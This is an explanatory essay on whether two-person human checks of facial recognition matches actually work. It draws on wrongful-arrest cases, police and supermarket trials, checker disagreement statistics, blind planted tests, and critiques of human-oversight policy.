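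The police had several ways to test the match without comparing faces again. The man at McDonald's had picked up an order placed in advance, so the restaurant probably had an account name and a payment record. The manager also recognised him as a regular customer, which would be unlikely for someone from the other end of the state. According to the lawsuit, police never asked for the order records or searched for footage of his earlier visits.

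The lead investigator, Scott O'Connell, checked licence-plate readers, which had not recorded Dillon's vehicles in Jacksonville Beach within 48 hours of the incident. This was only weak evidence for Dillon, who could have travelled in someone else's car, but it should at least have prompted another check. The complaint, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*, alleges that O'Connell left important evidence in Dillon's favour out of the warrant application. Police arrested Dillon in August 2024, and prosecutors dropped the case after his lawyer showed that he had been at work.

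These are Dillon's allegations, and no court has yet decided them. If they are accurate, the investigator sought outside evidence but counted it only when it supported the match. An order to "corroborate" would not have helped much, because O'Connell could have said that he had tried.

In 2025, Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, told a reporter that if anyone offered him a match as probable cause, he would probably throw them out of his office. Richardson was arrested early the next year.

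By June 2026, the ACLU had identified at least 15 people whom American police had wrongly arrested since 2019 because of false face matches, up from 14 in April. The true number could be much higher, since a person who takes a plea deal or can't afford to sue may never come to the ACLU's attention. The count also can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many searches police ran or how many false matches officers discarded.

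### Why a line-up is not a second check

If police choose a suspect by searching for a look-alike, a witness who identifies that suspect does not independently corroborate the software's match. Although the witness saw the crime, both the witness and the software are responding to the same resemblance.

The other people in the line-up, known as fillers, make this worse. As the ACLU argues in Dillon's lawsuit, police choose fillers who resemble the candidate, not the perpetrator. Suppose we could measure how different two faces look as a distance. If the fillers differ from the candidate in ways that have nothing to do with how the candidate differs from the perpetrator, then on average:

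(filler to perpetrator)² = (filler to candidate)² + (candidate to perpetrator)²

If the candidate is one unit from the perpetrator and each filler is one unit from the candidate, the fillers are about 1.4 units from the perpetrator. A witness who picks whoever looks most like the perpetrator will therefore tend to pick the innocent candidate, even if the police run the line-up perfectly. In the experiment by Argueta and colleagues, witnesses more often picked strangers whom software had found in larger databases, which suggests the effect is real. Showing the same line-up to a second witness, as in Richardson's case, does not remove the effect.

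Police sometimes make mistakes in running line-ups too. In St. Louis, detectives searched a database of more than 250,000 police photographs for a man who had assaulted a security guard. Their image was blurred, and a hood and a medical mask hid much of the face. The search returned Christopher Gatlin as one of the candidates. Biometric Update's *Amazon Rekognition faces scrutiny in false arrest lawsuit* describes how police then showed a six-person line-up to the guard, who had suffered a brain injury and said repeatedly that he could not remember his attackers. He first leaned towards another man, then wavered, and chose Gatlin after an officer encouraged him to consider features such as complexion and clothing. Gatlin spent about 17 months in jail. In February 2024, after the defence obtained the officers' video of the line-up, a judge threw out the identification.

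A line-up can still make an arrest lawful. In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. A face search had produced her photograph, and the victim had picked it from a line-up. Ed White reports in *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* that a federal judge called the arrest troubling but dismissed Woodruff's lawsuit in August 2025 because her lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause. Her lawyer planned to appeal. On that reasoning, a detective can get legally adequate support for a false match by showing the look-alike's photograph to someone who saw the actual offender.

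### London: when either checker could say yes

The Metropolitan Police ran ten trials of live face recognition between 2016 and 2019. Fussey and Murray (2019) watched the last six from the control room and the street, and describe them in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*. The software has improved greatly since then, but few other accounts describe in such detail what officers do when they disagree.

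The six trials produced 42 alerts that could be analysed. Officers rejected 16 and tried to stop 26 people, four of whom they lost in the crowd. Identity checks on the other 22 showed that eight matches were right and 14 were wrong. Even if all 16 rejected alerts were false, the officers rejected only 16 of 30 known false matches, or 53%. Untrained volunteers rejected 79% of the hardest false matches in the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues.

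At least part of the reason was how the police combined the officers' opinions. During the final trial in Romford, in east London, the control room adopted a policy of stopping the person when officers disagreed. Unlike a unanimity rule, this policy required only one "yes", so adding a second officer made a mistaken stop more likely.

The police had also given officers on the street handheld devices, partly so that they could check the control room's decisions against the actual person. This was sensible because an officer a few metres away can judge height, build and age much better than someone looking at a camera still. But the devices showed each alert at the same moment as the control room's screens, along with weaker matches below the system's threshold. Officers with the devices never rejected a control-room decision to stop someone but frequently overruled decisions not to, so the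 extra check gave each false match a second chance of approval.

In the last trial, street officers made the final decision in at least five stops. Two of the people stopped were wanted, and the control room had rejected the match for one of them. The other three stops were mistakes, and Fussey and Murray report that the control room had rejected those matches too. Heeding the control room would therefore have prevented three mistaken stops but lost one arrest.

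Officers could also act too quickly for an objection to matter. During a trial in Soho, one officer in the van decided that a match was wrong because the two faces differed too much in age. A colleague had already left to stop the man, who turned out to be wanted. A unanimity rule would have let him go because of the mistaken objection, but every other match that day was either rejected by officers or never resolved. On other occasions, control room staff radioed a description to officers on the street while still discussing the match, to gain time. Every time, the officers tried to stop the person, even when the control room staff went on to reject the match. Explicitly telling the officers to watch the person but not approach could have gained the same time without committing anyone to a stop.

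Recent British deployments have produced far fewer errors. Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK POC of live facial recognition* gives the Home Office's results for immigration checks at the Welsh port of Holyhead in November 2025: about 7,500 faces, two interventions, one arrest and no false alerts. The Metropolitan Police's twelve alerts at Ilford in January 2026 were also all correct. Because these deployments had no false alerts, they can't show whether an officer who doubted one would now be overruled.

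### New Zealand: a two-person rule in supermarkets

Foodstuffs North Island, a grocery cooperative, tried live face recognition in 25 supermarkets from February to September 2024. It used watchlists of people who had behaved in seriously harmful ways. Two trained staff members had to verify each alert, which makes this one of the few large deployments with an explicit two-person rule.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island trial use of facial recognition technology* (2025) reports nearly 226 million face scans, including repeat scans of the same people, and 1,742 alerts. Staff confirmed 1,208 of these, leaving 534, or 31%, unconfirmed. According to Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use*, the independent evaluator, Scarlatti, found that about half of the alerts led staff to approach someone. Staff approached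 nine people who were not the person on the watchlist and asked two of them to leave.

Nine errors in roughly 870 approaches is about 1%. If the 534 unconfirmed alerts were all false matches, staff stopped about 98% of the false ones, far more than people manage in experiments. That 98% is probably too high, because some of the 534 may have been genuine matches that staff rejected or never finished checking. More than 300 confirmed alerts also seem to have led to no approach, so nobody would have discovered an error among them. Consumer NZ's *Foodstuffs North Island's facial recognition trial* made a similar objection to the company's early figures, which divided the known errors by all alerts instead of by the number of people staff had approached.

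The records are also incomplete. Sagen, in *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, a guest post for a civil liberties group, cites the inquiry's estimate that the verification process failed up to 13 times, when staff approached someone without two people having verified the match or discovered afterwards that they had the wrong person. Notes on another 104 alerts were unclear or missing something important. For 31 of those, staff had definitely approached the customer but had not recorded whether the match was right. Sagen adds these 104 alerts to the 13 failures to get 117 potential failures. That is a fair upper limit but a poor estimate, because a badly written note does not mean staff got the wrong person.

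The evaluator attributed all nine mistaken approaches to failures in the human process, which suggests that the rule often failed because people did not follow it. A supermarket can require two approvals but have no way to stop an employee from approaching a customer after the first. Blaming only the human process is slightly odd, though, since the software presumably produced the false matches that the staff failed to stop.

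The best-known mistake happened in Rotorua. 1News' *Foodstuffs claims success in facial recognition trial* (2024) reported that staff made a woman leave even though she protested and showed identification. Like Jager in Reno, the staff had evidence against the match in front of them. The two-person rule let the checkers reject a match, but it gave the customer no reliable way to make them look again.

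Foodstuffs changed its verification process and gave staff more training. During the trial, it also raised the alert threshold from 90% to 92.5%, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Supermarket trial of FRT inquiry results announced*. Biometric Update's *New Zealand's privacy watchdog okays Foodstuffs facial recognition trial* reports no further harmful misidentifications after the changes. Because there were only two harmful cases beforehand and Foodstuffs made several changes at once, it is impossible to tell which change helped or whether the improvement was luck. The commissioner found that the trial complied with privacy law, and the safeguards were a key reason.

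### Requiring evidence from outside the images

Some American authorities have begun to restrict what police may do with a match, however many people have confirmed it. In 2024, Detroit paid $300,000 to settle a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom police had wrongly arrested for shoplifting after a face search. Its police may no longer make arrests based solely on a face recognition result, or any arrests based on a line-up that came from a face search. The second restriction rules out arrests made the way Woodruff's was.

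A federal court in Kentucky took a similar position on bare matches in November 2026. The case began when a man calling himself Ernesto Ramirez tried to cash a suspicious cheque at a bank in Florence. A detective, Ryan Kilmer, ran the bank's video through face recognition, which returned a police photograph of Alain Vizcay Osorio and a Facebook profile under another name. Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* reports that both men in the court file's images were Black and had facial hair, but that their head shapes, features and complexions differed. Kilmer stated in the criminal complaint that he had compared the photograph with the video and that the two men matched. Osorio spent 15 days in custody. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he proved that he had been at work in Nebraska, where he lived.

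Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit, saying that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). The judge also denied Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated clearly established law. This early ruling relies on Osorio's version of events, and Kilmer denies wrongdoing. It also does not settle whether agreement between two trained examiners would count as corroboration, because the reported facts include no second examiner.

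The next table shows what finally cleared five of the people in these cases.

| Person | Evidence that cleared them | Who found or produced it | Time in custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Killinger | Video of the banned man | A police detective, after the arrest | Several hours |
| Angela Lipps | Bank records | Her lawyer | More than five months |
| Jalil Richardson | Time cards | Not reported | 86 days |
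| Robert Dillon | Evidence that he was at work | His lawyer | Overnight |
| Alain Vizcay Osorio | Evidence that he was at work | Osorio | 15 days |

All of this evidence existed before the arrests, and none of it required better face comparison. Such evidence can also disappear. In Britain, a shop wrongly accused a customer after a face recognition alert. Video of his previous visit cleared him, but the shop would have deleted it three days later, according to Biometric Update's *Human error blamed for false accusation at retailer using facial recognition*.

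### Whether outside evidence makes the second checker unnecessary

For an arrest based on old footage, good outside evidence is a better safeguard than a second look at the images. But the second checker can still help before anyone looks for that evidence.

Finding an alibi means investigating someone who may be innocent. A detective may ask their employer about them, obtain their bank records or get a warrant for their phone's location. At the volunteers' error rates, adding a second checker would spare between eight and 17 people that intrusion for every 100 of the hardest false matches, depending on how often the two checkers made the same mistakes. It would also end some inquiries into the right person.

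Live alerts give a stronger reason to keep both the second checker and outside corroboration. Corroboration usually begins when an officer stops the person and asks for identification, so it can prevent an arrest, but only a check of the images can prevent the stop. The second check therefore fits naturally before anyone approaches the person, and corroboration before anyone arrests them.

Requiring outside evidence also means that police would sometimes have to leave a correctly identified offender at large, because some crimes leave little evidence except a face on camera. Police could still interview the person or keep looking for evidence, but that may not be enough if the person is violent. Agreement between two skilled examiners might then be the best evidence available. That is a reason to make their comparison as independent as possible, but it doesn't make their agreement corroboration.

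Outside evidence supports a match more strongly when police would be unlikely to have it if the match were false. A look-alike could easily be picked from a line-up, and a search of local police photographs will mostly return people who live nearby, so neither a line-up pick nor a nearby address adds much. The name on the McDonald's order would have been far more informative, because it had no connection with anyone's face. Maryland's 2024 law requires independently obtained evidence, but a lawyer at the ACLU of Maryland complains that the state has not specified what further investigation police must do.

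In some of these cases, written policies already limited how police could use a match. Florence's police policy treated a match only as a lead, and according to Lipps's lawsuit, the policies of West Fargo and North Dakota forbade officers to rely on a match alone. But nobody outside the investigation both knew about the match and could refuse to proceed without more evidence. A judge who signs warrants could be that person, but only if the police explain where the suspect's name came from. Kilmer's complaint said only that he had found Osorio's photograph "using investigative tools". Judge Meredith saw good reason to believe that the warrant would have been refused if Kilmer had given a full account.

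## How to tell a working second check from a formality

Two confirmations in a log can come from two careful comparisons, one comparison and a signature, or two quick clicks. The entries the AI Act requires could look the same in all three cases. The difference matters because a judge may trust a warrant application more if two trained people confirmed the match. To tell these cases apart, an organisation needs to know how often its checkers disagree and how they judge matches for which it already knows the correct answer.

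### How often two checkers should disagree

Suppose a system raises 1,000 alerts, of which 40 are false, and two people judge every alert without knowing each other's answer. Each confirms 90% of the genuine matches and 20% of the false ones. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 18% of the genuine matches (2 × 0.9 × 0.1) and 32% of the false ones (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). That makes about 186 disagreements, 173 on genuine matches and 13 on false ones.

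If the log contains only ten disagreements, the checkers are either far more accurate than assumed or not independent. Independent checkers would disagree this rarely only if each were wrong about just one alert in 200. If they are only as accurate as assumed, the expected number of disagreements is 186 × (1 − *r*), where *r* is the correlation between their answers, so ten disagreements imply a correlation of about 0.95.

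The expected number of refusals also depends on which alerts the second checker sees. An independent second checker who receives only the 872 alerts the first has confirmed should refuse about 93. A manager who expected 186 would wrongly suspect that the second check was a formality.

The next table shows what different pairs would produce if both people answered all 1,000 alerts.

| How the pair works | Disagreements | False matches both accept, out of 40 |
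|---|---|---|
| Both check independently | 186 | 2 |
| Both check, with a correlation of 0.5 | 93 | 5 |
| Both check, with a correlation of 0.95 | 10 | 8 |
| One checks, the other approves everything | 128 | 8 |
| Both reject a random tenth without looking | 180 | 32 |
| Both approve everything | 0 | 40 |

A very low number is therefore a good reason to investigate, but a normal number is weak evidence that the check works. Two people who reject alerts at random disagree almost as often as two who work properly. When one person approves everything, the total still looks normal, and the problem would be visible only in a log of each person's answers.

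### Disagreement in real laboratories

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which examines evidence mainly for the city's police, checks some of its firearms comparisons blind. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the two examiners reached different conclusions in eight of 40 such checks. That is close to the 19% in the example, although with so few checks the true rate could be from about one in ten to one in three. In all eight cases the examiners then talked until they agreed, so a log of final conclusions would show 40 agreements.

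Fingerprint disagreements can disappear from the record in the same way. *Resolving Latent Conflict* (Rairden, Garrett and colleagues, 2017) examines about 2,000 fingerprint cases at the Houston laboratory. Examiners there who disagree may first consult each other, and only unresolved disputes go to a supervisor or to the examiners as a group. The FBI Laboratory does not count consultations as disagreements. Examiners can reasonably discuss a difficult print, but the log should keep the answer each gave beforehand.

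Houston's fingerprint examiners also seem to apply different standards. Gardner, Kelley and Neuman (2020), in *Latent Print Comparison and Examiner Conclusions*, found that one examiner reported a potential match in 13.3% of database searches and another in 27.1%. Part of the gap may come from the cases, because the two worked on different prints and some databases were nearly five times as likely as others to produce a potential match. If they had reported matches at these rates on the same prints, they would have disagreed on at least 13.8% of them.

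The clearest comparison between blind and informed checks comes from real firearms cases in Europe. *Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison* reports that second examiners disagreed with 42.3% of the first examiners' conclusions when they worked blind, and with 12.5% when they knew the conclusion. The disagreements were about how strong the evidence was, so yes-or-no answers should differ less often.

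Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, add that the gap was wider when the first examiner had higher professional status than the second. They call informed checks "worse than ineffective" because they make it look as though two people reached the same answer independently. That claim goes further than the evidence, because an informed checker can still notice a clerical error, and nobody knew the true answers in the European cases, so the extra disagreements may have included new mistakes as well as corrections. But the false impression of independence is a problem when police or prosecutors present the second confirmation to a court.

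An organisation can find its own baseline rate of disagreement by making every check blind for a while. The US Army's criminal investigation laboratory did this with all its fingerprint comparisons for six months, and also hid whether the known print had come from a database search (Wortman, 2018, *A Case Impact and Operational Cost Analysis of Blind Verifications*). If disagreements rise sharply during such a period, much of the earlier agreement probably came from deference.

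### Planted matches

Disagreement rates cannot show who was right. To find that out, an organisation has to know the true answers, and false matches in real use are usually too rare to provide a good test. The Western Australian trial produced nine in about four months. A checker who had seen and rejected all nine might still accept up to 28% of false matches in the long run.

That figure comes from a short calculation. If a checker accepts a share *p* of false matches, the chance of rejecting *n* in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

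*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large

Planting known non-matches among the real alerts helps estimate how often the second checker wrongly accepts one. If a checker rejects all 60 planted non-matches, about as many as a competence test would need, the upper limit on that error rate is about 5%. If the checker accepts one of the 60, the limit rises to nearly 8%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 tests without a mistake.

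Planted cases can also show whether two people make the same mistakes. Suppose both check the same 60 non-matches and each wrongly accepts 12. If their errors are independent, we would expect two or three of those acceptances to be the same. About seven in common would suggest a correlation of 0.5.

Airports have long used this method in baggage screening. Software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag, and notifies the screener afterwards that it was a test. The added pictures also make threats seem less rare, which matters because people miss more mismatched faces when mismatches are uncommon.

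Forensic laboratories usually test their staff openly instead. *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity* points out that the examiners in existing fingerprint error studies knew they were being tested, so error rates in ordinary casework may differ. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which laboratories made more false positive and false negative errors on samples disguised as normal work.

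### What the Houston tests measured

The Houston laboratory began planting test cases in 2015 and aimed for them to make up about 5% of its casework. By the end of 2018, its staff had completed 901 of them across six disciplines. They recognised 51 as tests, and the laboratory judged all 901 results satisfactory.

For the fingerprint tests, volunteers left prints on everyday objects, and the laboratory entered their full sets of prints in the local police database under false names. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* reports 141 completed tests. Examiners recognised four of them as tests.

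This perfect record is less informative about false matches than it looks, because the person who had left the print was in the database, so the tests mainly measured whether examiners could find the right person. Some tests covered only the work of making prints visible, and an examiner who followed the correct procedure could pass those without producing a usable print. A test for a two-person rule should mostly use close look-alikes, with the right person absent.

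Each kind of error also needs enough tests of its own. From 189 planted blood samples, Houston's director could show with 95% confidence that the error rate was below 3% for positive samples, but only that it was below 9% for negative ones, because there were far fewer of them. *A part-declared blind testing program in firearms examination* (2018) describes another small test, in which none of the examiners' 22 conclusions about cartridge cases from different guns was misleading. By the formula above, their error rate could still have been as high as 13%.

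Planted cases should also vary in difficulty. Scurich and Albright discuss a non-blind 2023 test in which 98% of firearms examiners correctly excluded a bullet from a completely different type of gun. For three bullets from another gun, about 19% of the answers were false identifications. An obviously different face will reveal that a checker isn't looking, but a look-alike is needed to find out whether a checker who does look can tell similar faces apart. An organisation should report results for easy and hard cases separately, because an average would depend mostly on how many easy pairs the test included.

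### Cost, trust and realism

Planted tests take staff time, but the materials can be cheap. Houston spent about $16,000 on its first batch of blood samples. In 2018, it spent $20 on supplies for fingerprint tests and paid $6,060 for outside fingerprint tests. Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme like theirs needs at least two full-time staff. Testing face checkers should take less work, since suitable photographs already exist.

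The number of tests is a bigger obstacle for a small operation. Planting 5% extra alerts in the Western Australian trial would have meant about 15 tests for the whole team. Giving ten checkers 60 tests each would have required 600 answers to planted alerts, in a trial that had 292 real alerts. A small force could combine everyone's results, but the average might hide one careless checker. It could also give more of the tests during searches of old footage, when checkers have more time.

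Houston told its laboratory examiners in advance about its programme of secret tests and promised to treat mistakes like any other quality problem. Anyone who spots a planted case wins a $10 gift card, and a wrong guess costs a dollar. Staff reportedly enjoy the contest, although some scholars had predicted that they would resent secret tests as underhand. Some of the evidence for this enjoyment comes from people who run the programme. The prize also made staff unusually alert to possible tests, so they may have worked more carefully than usual. That is good for the work, but the results may not apply to a laboratory without such a programme.

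Realism is the hardest of the three problems. Houston's examiners recognised tests because the handwriting was too neat for a police officer's, or because the fingerprints were in places where nobody would grip a crowbar. So the people who prepared the cases began writing with their other hand. Their experience suggests that an organisation can make most tests convincing, but only by learning from the ones that examiners recognise.

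A planted face can look like any other candidate in a search of old footage. In a live control room, the software could show a false match, but it would have to withdraw the alert before an officer approached anyone. Withdrawing it in time is easy if the system holds every alert until both checkers have answered. If officers routinely set off before then, as they sometimes did in London, the organisation has to stop that happening before it can test anyone safely.

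### Ben Green's objection

A police force that has never measured how well its checkers perform can still cite them in its defence when people question the software. Green (2022) reviewed 41 policy documents on human oversight in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* and argues that rules like the two-person check often serve this purpose. In Green's account, governments reassure the public by promising that a person will oversee a controversial algorithm, but research suggests that people cannot do this reliably. The promise therefore makes a flawed system acceptable without fixing it. When something goes wrong, the person who approved the decision takes the blame, even though others chose the software and decided how to use it.

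One of Green's examples is the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit. The companies that produced the system blamed the police investigation. Detroit's police chief also blamed "sloppy" investigative work and said face recognition had not failed. The department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had decided to use it. The evaluation of the New Zealand supermarket trial similarly attributed all nine mistaken approaches to human error.

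The claim that people can't oversee algorithms is weaker for face matching than for many of the systems Green discusses. Several of those systems predict things a judge can't look up, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. A face checker can compare the two pictures, and untrained volunteers rejected about four in five of the hardest false matches. But Green says that even if the checks worked, oversight rules would still let leaders and vendors avoid responsibility.

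Green also criticises the idea that people should overrule an algorithm regularly to prove that their oversight is meaningful, because they often overrule it wrongly. The same caution applies to disagreement between checkers, because staff could meet a target for refusals by rejecting matches at random.

Under Green's alternative, an agency could adopt a system only after publishing a written justification, with evidence that any proposed human oversight works, and winning public approval. Planted tests could supply part of that evidence. But Green wants to ban police face recognition altogether, partly because of its effects on civil liberties and on Black residents, and better checkers would not answer that objection.

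### Organised distrust

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, accepts that human overseers are fallible and proposes designing institutions to allow for this, as democracies do with elections and courts. Laux wants organisations to justify their oversight, ideally with tests, and publish the results. The people affected should be able to complain or sue. Outside auditors should rotate so that they do not go easy on a client to win more work, though frequent rotation could leave them less experienced.

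Laux suggests that the two-person rule in Article 14(5) may protect against bad incentives, just as a jury of twelve limits the harm one corrupt juror can do. Laux argues that if the aim is better judgement, the law should add a third person, because two are almost always too few to benefit from combining their opinions. That makes sense for a majority vote, but if both people must confirm a match, adding a third to settle disagreements would let more false matches through.

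Laux also distinguishes people who help make a decision from those who review it afterwards. Both checkers belong to the first group, so somebody else should plant the tests and examine the disagreements. Otherwise, the checkers, who want the process to look effective, would choose how difficult the tests are.

The AI Act does not require such tests. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, called for them while the law was still a proposal. The Act does require providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for reducing that bias between providers and deployers. But Skitka's training experiment showed that awareness alone is not enough.

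Checkers' skills may also fade. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that people stay competent to oversee AI through practice, but that AI now does much of the work that gave them practice. A face checker who sees almost only genuine matches gets little practice at rejecting false ones. Planted cases can provide that practice if the checker learns the right answer afterwards.

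Publishing the results would also make it harder to shift blame onto the checkers. If a police force reports that its checkers accept one in five planted look-alikes, its chief cannot easily blame the next wrongful arrest on one detective's carelessness. The chief knew the error rate and could have chosen better checkers, raised the threshold or required outside evidence before an arrest.
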